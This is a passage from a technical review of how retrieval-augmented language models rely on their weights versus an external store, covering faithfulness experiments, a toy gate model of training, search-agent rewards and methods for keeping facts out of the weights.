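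Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, tested three such models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first identified which of several possible answers each model consistently accepted, then gave it passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model accepted that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. They instructed the models to answer from the passage alone and ignore prior knowledge.

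| Accuracy when told to use only the passage | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 63.0% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 46.9% | 43.5% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can't fully suppress the knowledge in their weights, even when told to. The OLMo result adds little, because a difference of 4 points on 177 questions could easily be chance, but the other two models had thousands of questions each. The passage also interfered with memory. When Qwen was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction lowered its accuracy from 82.8% to 65.6%. So the results are better evidence that these models mix the two sources than that they rely more on their weights than on the passage. A wrong answer is also not necessarily the remembered one, since each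 question had four options.

Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, looked at how firmly a model holds each fact. They put every question to the model in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. If $N_i$ of the $n = 7$ answers fall into group $i$, the memory strength is

$$S = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{n} \log \frac{N_i}{n}.$$

The score has a maximum of 0, when all seven answers agree. One differing answer lowers it to about −0.41, below the −0.25 cut-off for the strongest group, so that group contains only questions with seven matching answers. The score measures consistency rather than truth, but consistency is what matters in a test of bypass.

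They then showed the model one sentence that contradicted its answer, and had it choose between its own answer, the false one and "uncertain". In every model, stronger memory went with more answers from memory. The overall results also differed greatly between models:

| Model | NQ: own answer | NQ: false answer | NQ: uncertain | NQ: own answer after three differently worded sentences | PopQA: own answer |
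|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 26.4% | 59.9% | 13.7% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.5% | 75.2% | 5.4% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.0% | 56.4% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

(NQ is Natural Questions, which asks about better-known subjects than PopQA does.)

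Claude 3.5's results again show why the third category, "uncertain", matters. Its memorisation ratio is only 3%, from $2.0/(2.0+56.4)$, but it chose "uncertain" so often that it followed the false sentence little more often than GPT-4 did. For someone who wants edits to the store to take effect, an "uncertain" answer is also a failure, though a safer one than a confident answer that is out of date.

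The wording of the entry also made a large difference. GPT-4 kept its own answer half the time when the false entry was one sentence, but only 11% of the time when the entry gave the same content in three differently worded sentences. Repeating the original sentence three times lowered the rate to 17%. A document index often returns several passages on the same fact, so a test with a single sentence may exaggerate bypass in normal use. A fact database, however, gives the model only one short value.

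### Why the results differ

These findings are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. In both the tracing experiment and the table above, Llama-2 7B relied heavily on the text it was given. Li and colleagues point out that the tracing studies covered only a few older models and didn't consider memory strength.

Familiarity explains much of the rest. The T5 model of Longpre and colleagues kept familiar answers far more often than unfamiliar ones, and all six models in the table kept their own answer more often on Natural Questions than on PopQA. A test on obscure facts can make a model look faithful to its store only because its weights don't contain the answer. Farahani and Johansson ruled this out by keeping only questions that Atlas could answer unaided, although answering correctly once is a weaker requirement than answering correctly across seven wordings.

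A model's design and training also affect whether it follows a false entry. Atlas had learned to answer with a retriever, while GPT-4 received a contradictory sentence in a prompt and may have learned during training to distrust false statements. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Larger versions of T5 relied more on their weights, but Llama-2 70B kept its own answer less often than Llama-2 7B, and the smaller Llama-3.2 3B kept its own answer more often than either.

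All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Even two models from the same company, ChatGPT and GPT-4, differed by 30 points on Natural Questions, so none of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a current model. The test is easy enough to repeat on whichever model is in use.

### Right answers that no document supports

There is a proxy for reliance on the weights that needs no false entries. The researcher takes the questions for which no retrieved document contains the answer, and counts how many the model gets right anyway. This is the parametric answer rate:

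$$P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{no retrieved document contains the answer}).$$

The 11.8% that Lewis and colleagues reported for their system on Natural Questions is an early example.

*Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called the unsupported correctness rate. For a set of questions about images, it is the share a model answers correctly when the retriever has failed to return the correct sources. The rate was 26% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did its own retrieval in this test, compared with 59% accuracy when it had found the right sources.

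Some of that 26% comes from guessing, because the answers in their test were yes or no, colours, shapes and numbers, which a model can often guess correctly. With random sources, the open model Qwen2 scored 26% before additional training on this question set and 44.9% afterwards. Carragher and colleagues interpret the increase as more memorisation, but the training could also have taught the model which colours and numbers are the most common answers. This test therefore needs a guessing floor, as residual accuracy does.

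Another problem is that the rate they measured depends on the retriever. For Qwen2, it rose from 26% with random sources to 43.8% with the best retriever, although the model's weights didn't change. They attribute this to errors in the labels that mark which sources are correct. A good retriever probably returns sources that contain the answer but aren't labeled as correct, so the measure counts a supported answer as unsupported.

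The prompt can push the rate in the other direction. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) tested models on questions for which none of the top five documents contained the answer string. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 7B answered 1.4% correctly, Mistral 7B 4.7%, GPT-4o-mini 2.0% and Gemma 7B 0.09%. But the prompt had invited the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents didn't contain the answer, and Gemma did so 52% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 44%. These two models may have held many of the answers in their weights and followed the instruction not to give them.

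Even a perfectly measured parametric answer rate can't replace testing with false entries, because it covers only the questions on which the store failed. Models A and B would both fall back on their weights for those questions and could have the same rate. Like residual accuracy, the rate measures how well a model can answer when the store doesn't supply the answer. Only changing the entry can show whether the model uses its weights when the store does have the answer.

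## How training can teach a model to ignore its store

Training raises the probability of the correct next token, and the loss is the same whether that probability came from the store or from the weights. Once the weights alone can produce a date such as "August 15, 1769", looking it up no longer lowers the loss. If the store is sometimes wrong, using it can raise the loss, so training can teach the model to ignore it.

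### A toy gate

A toy model, far simpler than any real network, shows when this happens. Let the right answer have probability $s$ if the model uses only the store, and $w$ if it uses only its weights. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two routes:

$$p = g\,s + (1-g)\,w.$$

The loss is $L = -\log p$, and its slope in $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -\frac{s-w}{p}.$$

Training moves $g$ to lower the loss, so a negative slope opens the gate and a positive slope closes it. Since $p$ is always positive, the direction depends only on which route is more accurate.

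Suppose $s = 0.7$, because the search sometimes fetches the wrong entry, and the gate starts at 0.5. When a fact is new, the weights give the right answer a probability of $w = 0.05$, so $p = 0.375$, the slope is about −1.73, and the gate opens. After many repetitions the weights have memorised the fact and $w = 0.95$. At the same gate value, $p = 0.825$, the slope is about +0.30, and the gate closes.

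Closing the gate improves the model's prediction for the memorised fact but harms its prediction for another new fact, for which $w$ is again 0.05. The probability of the right answer to the new fact falls from 0.635 with the gate at 0.9 to 0.115 with the gate at 0.1, although the store is as good as before.

In the toy model one gate serves every fact, so it settles at a compromise that depends on the training data. If every training example concerns either a new fact or a memorised one, with the values of $w$ above, the average loss is lowest at these settings:

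| Share of examples about memorised facts | Gate | Probability of the right answer on a new fact |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.05 |

The toy model's strongest assumption is that all facts share a single gate. Engram computes its gate from the context and the retrieved vector, so the gate could in principle close for familiar facts and stay open for new ones. The model would still bypass the store for familiar facts, but it wouldn't fail on new ones. The result also depends on the store being less accurate than the weights. With $s = 0.99$ and $w = 0.95$, the slope stays negative and the gate stays open however often the fact is repeated.

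### When the store is accurate from the start

The loss also has a slope in $w$, which determines how hard training pushes the weights to learn a fact:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\frac{1-g}{p}.$$

For a new fact with no store ($g = 0$), this slope is −20. With the store at $s = 0.7$ and the gate at 0.5, it is −1.33. With the store at $s = 0.99$ and the gate at 0.9, it is −0.11, so the push to memorise is about 180 times weaker than with no store. The weights then learn little, the store remains the better route, and the gate stays open. Either outcome reinforces itself, and which one occurs depends partly on which route becomes accurate first.

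Some results from real systems support this. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) interprets the results of several models trained with retrieval as a sign that such training can move knowledge out of the parameters and into the store. The T-REx scores of Zhao and colleagues' models also suggest this, since their backbones held less knowledge than matched models without a store. But even a push of 0.11 can add up to memorisation over enough repetitions.

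A store can also be too accurate in training. *REALM* (2020) describes a system that learned to fill in missing words with the help of retrieved documents. If a document contained the original sentence, the backbone could copy the missing word from it. When this happened too often, the retriever learned to match exact wording instead of subject. The system therefore excluded documents containing the original sentence during training.

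### Retrieval collapse

In preliminary experiments, Lewis and colleagues found that on some tasks, such as writing stories, the model came to bypass its store completely. The retriever learned to return the same documents whatever the input. The backbone then learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART, the language model it was built on. They call this retrieval collapse and suggest that stories may require less factual knowledge, or that long outputs may give the retriever a less informative training signal. They give no figures and don't settle on either explanation.

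A milder effect appeared on MS MARCO, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. For questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval, the model learned to fetch the same set of documents. Fetching them seems to have effectively turned retrieval off, which suggests that a model can learn to bypass its store selectively. On Natural Questions the retriever didn't collapse, and training it along with the backbone raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%.

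*REALM* explains how a collapse could begin. Early in training, an untrained retriever returns documents that have nothing to do with the input, so the backbone learns to ignore them. After that, the retriever gets no useful signal and can't improve, which the paper calls "a vicious cycle". The mathematics behind this is close to that of the toy gate. When the right output is $y$, training changes the retriever's score for document $z$ in proportion to

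$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right] p(z \mid x).$$

Training raises a document's score if that document makes the right output more likely than the average document does. But if the backbone ignores the retrieved documents, $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the same for every document, so the bracket is zero and the retriever gets no training signal.

The system could also "retrieve" an empty document for inputs that need no outside knowledge. Suppose there is one real document, with probability $g$, and the empty one, with probability $1-g$. The formula then becomes

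$$r = g(1-g)\,\frac{s-w}{p},$$

which is the toy model's slope with the sign reversed, multiplied by $g(1-g)$. The extra factor makes a nearly closed gate slow to reopen. For a new fact that the store holds, the push is 0.51 at $g = 0.1$, 0.11 at $g = 0.01$ and only 0.01 at $g = 0.001$. A model that has mostly stopped using its store can therefore recover quite easily if it meets enough new facts, while one that has stopped almost entirely may not.

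To avoid the cold start, the system's designers first trained the retriever to find the document that a given sentence came from. They also hid names and dates rather than random words, so that the backbone often needed outside knowledge to fill the gap. Hiding random words instead lowered the share of test questions whose answer appeared in the top five documents from 38.5% to 24.2%, and lowered accuracy after further training on questions from 38.2% to 32.3%. This fits Lewis and colleagues' suggestion that retrieval learns poorly from tasks that require little factual knowledge.

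### Poor retrieval during training

The backbone can learn to ignore retrieved passages even if the retriever doesn't collapse. Longpre and colleagues trained copies of T5 on passages of varying quality by replacing the top search result with lower-ranked ones. Models whose training passages contained the answer less often had higher memorisation ratios when later tested with false passages. Training on passages that always contained the answer reduced the ratio.

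In the test, every model got a passage that stated an answer, so poor retrieval there can't explain the difference. The models must have learned during training how much to rely on a passage. In the toy gate, poor retrieval during training lowers $s$, so the weights overtake the store sooner. With $s = 0.4$, the gate starts to close once $w$ passes 0.4, well before the model can reliably recall the fact from its weights.

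Training with good retrieval makes a model rely more on its store. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a design that reads many passages at once. After training on several passages from a retriever that usually found the answer, the model had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. The ratio also stayed low on datasets the model hadn't trained on. Better training may not explain the whole effect, because the experiments also varied the number of passages used in testing, and a model is more likely to give a false answer when several passages repeat it.

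Training should include some wrong passages. Real retrievers return many of them, and a backbone trained only on correct passages gets no training signal to reject them.

### Facts that reach the weights anyway

**Many passes over the same facts.** Repetition raises $w$, and popular facts are repeated most. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested models on a set of questions called PopQA, using Wikipedia page views as a rough proxy for how often people write about a subject. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25% of all the questions correctly from its weights, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 35%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, however, the two scored 16% and 19%, so most of the larger model's gain was in knowledge of popular subjects.

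Larger models can therefore recall more facts from their weights instead of using the store, mostly popular ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger versions of T5 kept their own answers more often. Page views don't measure how often a fact is repeated in the training text, though, so the link to repetition is indirect.

*VerlTool* (2025), which describes a system for training models to use tools, reports a more direct case. A model learned to answer questions by writing SQL, a language for querying databases, and could run its queries to check the results. It ran fewer queries as training went on, which the paper attributes to the model gradually memorising the results it expected. When the same system trained a model to search for long, varied documents, searches increased sharply, presumably because the model could not memorise so much text.

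**A store added to a finished model.** When someone adds a store to a model already trained on most of the internet, many facts start at $w = 0.95$ instead of 0.05. The slope in $g$ is positive from the first step, so new training on mostly familiar facts closes the gate before the model has learned to use the store. The model can also keep its existing knowledge after the store is added, as it did in Kaur and colleagues' LM-CORE.

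That result doesn't show that adding the store late causes bypass, because LM-CORE may have read its database whenever it could. A proper test would train the same model twice on the same text, once with the store added at the beginning of training and once at the end, and then put false entries in both stores.

A training method can mark some mentions of a fact as lookups and leave others unmarked. For example, the database model of Zhao and colleagues gets no training signal from the values its database returns. But if another article mentions "the emperor's birth in August 1769" without a lookup, the model learns from that sentence as usual. In the toy model, $g = 0$ for such a mention, so the slope in $w$ is −20. One unmarked mention pushes the weights as hard as 15 mentions with the gate half open.

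This leak could explain part of the 38.5% that the largest of these models scored on T-REx with its database off. A simple way to test this would be to count the unmarked mentions of each tested fact and check whether accuracy rises with the count.

### Models that decide whether to search

Many recent systems let the model choose whether to search at all. Researchers usually train these search agents with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, what matters is how each attempt compares with the others on the same question:

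$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

If the model gets a familiar question right every time, with or without a search, every reward equals the average and training doesn't favour either choice. If some searches return misleading documents, the attempts without a search score higher on average and become more common. If the question is unfamiliar, the attempts with a search do better. The effect of an outcome reward therefore depends on how $s$ compares with $w$, much as in the toy gate, and training can make searches more or less common.

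Experiments have found that training can make a model use a tool either more or less. *SAAS* (2026) trained a search agent with an outcome reward and found that it searched more and more, until it searched by default even when it didn't need to. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about the positions of objects in images, with a tool it could use to locate them. The agent used the tool about 20% of the time early in training but about 2% of the time after 80 steps, while its accuracy kept rising, to 59.2%. The tool isn't a store of facts, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that training can nearly eliminate tool use without a drop in accuracy that would alert researchers.

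Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, studied the mistakes such agents make. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on seven sets of questions. In some attempts, the model answered from memory even though the question required outside information. In others, it repeated a query or wrote one that the search engine couldn't use. The smaller model made at least one of these mistakes in 23.36% of its attempts. That figure is an upper limit on how often it skipped a necessary search, because it also includes the faulty queries.

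For the smaller model, the retrieved documents contained the answer in 43% of the faulty attempts and 64% of the others. Part of this gap arises because an agent that doesn't search retrieves nothing. Hard questions may also lead an agent to repeat its queries, so the gap doesn't measure how much damage the faults do. The prompt may have contributed to the skipped searches. It told the model that it could search if it lacked some knowledge and could otherwise answer directly, so the model had to judge what it knew.

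Wang and colleagues then split the training into two stages. In the first, the model earned a reward whenever the retrieved documents contained the right answer, regardless of its final answer. The second stage used the ordinary outcome reward. The share of faulty attempts fell to 6.96%, and average accuracy across the seven sets rose from 33.6% to 36.3%. When the first stage ran longer than about 50 steps, the model's answers abruptly got worse while its searches kept improving, so rewarding search alone evidently doesn't teach a model to use what it finds.

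### Rewards that favour skipping

Some rewards discourage searching on purpose, because each search costs time and money. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images and multiplies the score for a right answer by a penalty factor between 0 and 1 if the model searched. If the factor is $\lambda$, searching pays on average only when

$$\lambda s > w.$$

For example, if $\lambda = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, the model earns more reward by answering from its weights whenever $w$ is above 0.63. When $w$ is between 0.63 and 0.70, searching would be more accurate, but skipping the search earns more reward. Lowering $\lambda$ widens this range. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it starts at 0.35, so the model can earn more reward by skipping the search even when searching would be right almost twice as often.

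*AdaSearch* (2025) includes a comparison method with a more targeted reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus $\alpha$ for making the appropriate choice:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] + \alpha \cdot \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[\text{searched}] & \text{if } p < \rho \\ \mathbb{1}[\text{did not search}] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is presumably the model's success rate on the question without searching, and $\rho$ is a threshold. This avoids the blanket penalty, because the model gets more reward for searching when it doesn't know the answer. But when it does know the answer, the reward explicitly favors bypassing the store. In AdaSearch itself, the model first reasons in a separate step about whether it can answer unaided, then either answers or searches. Someone reading the output can then at least see that the model decided to skip the store and what reason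 it gave.

A reward can also favour skipping search without the designers intending it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, noticed that agents did better when they wrote their search queries with high confidence. They therefore rewarded a right answer only if every token of any search query had a probability above 0.4. Under this rule, a right answer after a low-confidence search earns nothing, while a right answer from memory earns the full reward. A model trained from scratch with this reward failed to learn to search effectively. They don't say why, but this asymmetry is a plausible reason. The same reward raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 34.4% when training started from a model that already knew how to search.

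Wu and colleagues also measured how often two 7-billion-parameter agents searched unnecessarily, which they call over-search. R1-Searcher could have answered without searching in 20.2% of its search steps, and Search-R1 in 27.7%. They measured under-search as the error rate in steps without a search, which was 63% for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. These error rates can include mistakes in reasoning about documents the agent has already found, so they don't measure the share of necessary searches that the agents skipped.

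Whether over-search is a fault depends on what the store is for. If the only aims are accuracy and speed, looking up a fact that the model can already state correctly is a waste. But if someone later corrects that fact in the store, the model needs the search to give the corrected answer. An agent trained to eliminate such searches will bypass the store for the facts it can state most reliably without it. A measure of under-search based on errors won't detect this, because those answers are still right at the time of the test.

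### When ignoring the store is more accurate

The PopQA experiments in *When Not to Trust Language Models* show that a model can have good reason to ignore what it retrieves. GPT-3 answered each question once from its weights and once with the top passage that a retriever called Contriever had found in Wikipedia. The questions fell into four groups:

| With the passage | From the weights alone | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
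|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. When it introduced an error, the retrieved passage usually didn't contain the answer.

These figures can be regrouped by whether the passage contained the answer. Adding a passage that contained it raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% to 84%, while adding one that didn't lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%. The parametric answer rate, which counts right answers given alongside unhelpful documents, would therefore have underestimated what GPT-3's weights could produce on the second group of questions by more than half.

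A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have scored 51%, compared with 41% for always retrieving and 34% for never retrieving. The researchers tried a simple rule called Adaptive Retrieval. For each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors, they chose a popularity threshold and retrieved only for subjects below it. Their best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. For the popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering, so some of the gain may come from those passages rather than from skipping retrieval.

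Small models almost always did better with retrieval, while GPT-3 needed it for only 40% of the questions when paired with an older, keyword-based search. Current models hold more facts in their weights than those of 2022, but they also have better retrievers and may be better at rejecting irrelevant passages, so the old thresholds won't apply to them.

Popularity is also only an indirect sign of whether the passage contains the answer, which is what matters. A model that reads each passage and ignores only the irrelevant ones could avoid most of the spoiled answers and still follow the store when it is right. Atlas seemed to do a crude version of this.

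### When bypass defeats the purpose

Bypassing the store is harmless if the store is there only to raise accuracy, the model's weights encode the fact correctly, and the fact won't change. For example, a model can give Napoleon's date of birth from memory, and it will answer sooner than if it used the store.

For facts that do change, bypass can be the more accurate policy at first and become the worse one later. Suppose that the weights answer 95% of a set of questions correctly and the store 70%. If a share $c$ of the answers then changes and someone keeps the store up to date, the accuracy of the weights falls to

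$$0.95\,(1-c),$$

which drops below 70% once about 26% of the answers have changed. Birthplaces will never reach that point, but the names of heads of government can reach it within a few years. Training can't anticipate this, because it scores the model against the answers that were right at the time.

If the store exists so that its owner can control or trace the model's answers, bypassing it defeats that purpose even when the answer is right, so accuracy is the wrong criterion. Well-known facts are most at risk. A system that skips retrieval for popular subjects would use a corrected entry about an obscure footballer but miss a similar correction about a president.

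## Training methods that keep facts out of the weights

A model can't bypass its store for a fact that its weights don't hold, so some training methods try to stop the backbone from learning facts at all. Others leave the facts in the weights and train the model to prefer the store. With the store off, a model can give a wrong answer either because it never learned the fact or because it learned to withhold it. To judge a method, we need to know both the residual accuracy and how the model was trained.

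### Taking the answer out of the loss

The fact-database method of Zhao and colleagues needs training text in which lookups already mark the facts. The researchers first had GPT-4o insert lookups into a small sample of passages. GPT-4o had access to each whole passage, so some of its queries relied on information that came later in the text. To filter these out, the researchers briefly trained a second model on the sample and discarded the tenth of the lookups that it predicted worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

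The database model trains on the annotated text with one change to the usual loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the token that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. In the Napoleon sentence, the date appears twice, and only the first copy is masked:

| Piece of the training text | In the loss? | What it trains the model to do |
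|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Write ordinary text |
| The token that opens a lookup | Yes | Recognise when to look something up |
| "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and the token that requests the value | Yes | Write the query |
| "August 15, 1769", as returned | No | Nothing |
| The token that closes the lookup | No | Nothing |
| "August 15, 1769", in the sentence | Yes | Copy the returned value |

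Without the mask, the model would be trained to predict the returned date from the query alone, as in a closed-book question. The second copy of the date is much less of a problem, because the first is only a few tokens back in the text. A model that has learned to copy gives the second a probability close to 1, so the loss creates little pressure to memorise it. The pressure is greater early in training, before the model can copy reliably, but this stage is probably short because the model has tens of millions of lookups to learn from.

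To check whether the mask works, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and tracked the loss on the returned values. The loss fell quickly with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed high with the mask, which they take as a sign that the facts aren't in the weights. This evidence is weak because the masked model isn't trained to predict the returned values. Its loss on them could be high even if it had learned Napoleon's birth date from other sentences and would write it after "Napoleon was born on" with lookups forbidden. The experiment also covers fine-tuning rather than the much longer initial training. Switching off the database is a better test, and with it off, the largest model still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements.

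The mask can miss facts, as one of the paper's annotated examples shows. In a sentence about the thesis of the astronomer Elsa van Dien, a lookup supplies the name of her supervisor, Donald Menzel. The sentence also says that the thesis discussed the Stark effect in the spectra of certain stars, but this part has no lookup, so the model trains on it as usual. Queries can also reveal facts, and their words are included in the loss. In another example, the query is for the company a man was "CEO Of", which implies that he ran one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs some factual knowledge to write good queries.

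The method also took about 3.2 times as much computation as training a standard 382-million-parameter model. Annotating the text, which only has to be done once, took about 1.5 times the standard model's computation, and the longer training on annotated text took the rest. Each token also took 2.2 times as long to generate. General language ability doesn't seem to have suffered. On five language-understanding tasks, the model averaged 37.8%, compared with 37.7% for the standard model. But guessing would score 30.7%, so models this small had little general ability that the method could have reduced.

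### How many facts to mark

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether every fact is worth moving to the database. They trained a standard model and a database model for one pass over the text and compared their losses on the words after each lookup. A larger difference means the lookup helps more. The difference was 3.23 for the name of Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor, but only 0.003 for the prefecture of Kagoshima District, because the district's name contains the answer.

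They then trained new models on text that kept only the most helpful lookups and turned the rest back into plain text. The share they kept is what they call the offloading ratio. (It describes the training text, unlike the offloading measure used so far, which describes what the backbone has failed to learn.) The scores at the two ends match those of the 176-million-parameter model:

| Share of lookups kept | FactScore with the database on |
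|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 17.2 |
| 50% | 26.1 |
| 75% | 27.1 |
| 90% | 29.2 |
| 100% | 30.6 |

The more helpful half of the lookups produced 78% of the total gain. Accuracy kept rising as more lookups were marked, so marking all of them worked best on this test.

These results measure how much the database helps, but not how much knowledge left the weights, because the paper gives no scores for the intermediate models with the database off. Those scores would be most informative for the last quarter of the lookups, which cover facts that a standard model predicts almost as well without help. The model is therefore most likely to store these facts in its weights and later bypass the database for them. Marking them for lookup adds only 3.5 points to FactScore, but it could matter much more to someone who wants to correct or delete them.

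### Replacing names with placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* describes a method that needs no database during training. A program replaces the names of people, places, organisations, works and so on with placeholders. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" might become "PERSON74 was born on August 15, 1769". Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, but PERSON74 refers to somebody else in another document. Dates and numbers stay in the text, and the model trains on them with the ordinary loss. It can learn from this sentence that people have birth dates, but it can't connect this date to Napoleon's name.

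When someone uses the model, the program replaces the names in the question and any passages with placeholders, and puts the real names back into the answer. The model can find PERSON74's date of birth in a passage without ever having associated that date with Napoleon.

The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text had placeholders. Placeholders sharply lowered closed-book accuracy at every model size. At 3 billion parameters, they lowered it from 40.3% to 3.8% on LAMA and from 39.7% to 1.9% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. By the offloading formula with a floor of zero, the model with placeholders lacks about 91% of the standard model's knowledge on LAMA. The corresponding figure for Zhao and colleagues' largest model on T-REx was 26%, though the two tests used different scoring rules.

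This test may be flawed. The paper states that names are also replaced with placeholders at inference. If that includes the closed-book questions, no model could answer them, because a question about when PERSON74 was born doesn't identify the person. Another experiment suggests that this doesn't explain the low score. A standard model trained further on text with placeholders still answered 28.5% of the closed-book questions correctly, which would hardly be possible if the questions had hidden the names. The paper also lists a closed-book score of 2.9% for the fully anonymised model when the test leaves names in place, but this is identical to the score with placeholders and could be a copying error.

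The further training itself had only a modest effect, lowering closed-book accuracy from 34.1% to 28.5%. To keep facts out of the weights, the placeholders have to be there from the start. They also have to replace nearly all the names, as a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models shows:

| Share of detected names replaced | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
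| None | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% | 44.5% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 48.1% |

With half of the names replaced, the model kept about 61% of its closed-book accuracy. This suggests that a model can learn many facts from a modest number of unmarked mentions, which also matters for Zhao and colleagues' method.

### Answering from good and bad evidence

Removing facts from the weights should matter most when the evidence in the prompt is incomplete, because a standard model can then use facts stored in its weights instead. The researchers tested this by shortening the evidence or adding irrelevant and misleading sentences. They also compared questions where a search had found the right passage with questions where it hadn't.

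| Condition | Standard model | Model trained with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Only the beginning of the evidence | 82.3 | 86.1 |
| Irrelevant or misleading sentences added | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| Search found the right passage | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Search missed the right passage | 54.3 | 62.7 |

With full evidence, the standard model and the model with placeholders scored almost the same. Shortening the evidence lowered the standard model's score by 8.9 points and the placeholder model's by 5.9. When allowed to decline, the placeholder model did so on 23% of the questions and the standard model on 14%. On Natural Questions, with passages from a keyword search, the placeholder model scored 44.9 and the standard model 35.7.

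In the last row of the table, a model with almost no facts in its weights still scored 62.7 without the right passage. It can't have remembered many of those answers. Other passages may have contained them, or the questions may have had only a few possible answers. Here too, the parametric answer rate would overstate what the weights hold.

A model without facts in its weights also doesn't always search its store. In a version of the test where the model decided whether to search, the one with placeholders searched on 56% of the Natural Questions and the standard model on 41%. The model with placeholders answered or declined the other 44% without searching, although it could have recalled very few of the answers.

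Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In one table, the model trained with placeholders scores 69.2% on a common-sense test, but no version in the main results scores above 48.3% on it. The size of the gains is therefore less certain than the collapse in closed-book accuracy, which appears in every pair.

This method also lets some identifying information through. In a manual check of 50 documents, the program had missed about 13% of the names, mostly rare ones. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without naming them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the subject of a text from the model's hidden states. It succeeded 52.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% when using the standard model's hidden states, but the paper doesn't give the success rate for guessing.

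The main drawback is that the model depends on someone supplying evidence, so a standard model has an advantage if the search fails completely. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of what commercial models train on. With more text, even a small share of missed names would expose the model to popular facts many times.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

Longpre and colleagues, who developed entity substitution as a test, also proposed using it in training. With their altered passage about Taiwan, the correct answer would be "Taiwan", and a model that answered "Germany" from memory would incur a high loss. In the toy model, using the weights for these examples gives a higher loss than using the passage, however familiar the original fact is, so the gate opens. *DisentQA* (2022) trains a model on altered passages to give two answers, one from the passage and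 one from memory, so that a user can see when they differ.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, provide figures for a method of this kind called KAFT, which they used as a comparison for their own. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and tested them on questions with passages that deliberately contradict known facts:

| Training | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
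|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning with altered passages (KAFT) | 82.0% | 5.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came with ordinary fine-tuning. The altered passages raised the share of answers that followed the passage by another 4 points, but didn't lower the share that came from memory. In a second test, Huang and colleagues used true passages that contradicted what the model wrongly remembered. Across the test's six question sets, the average share of answers from memory was again almost the same, at 6.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9% with KAFT.

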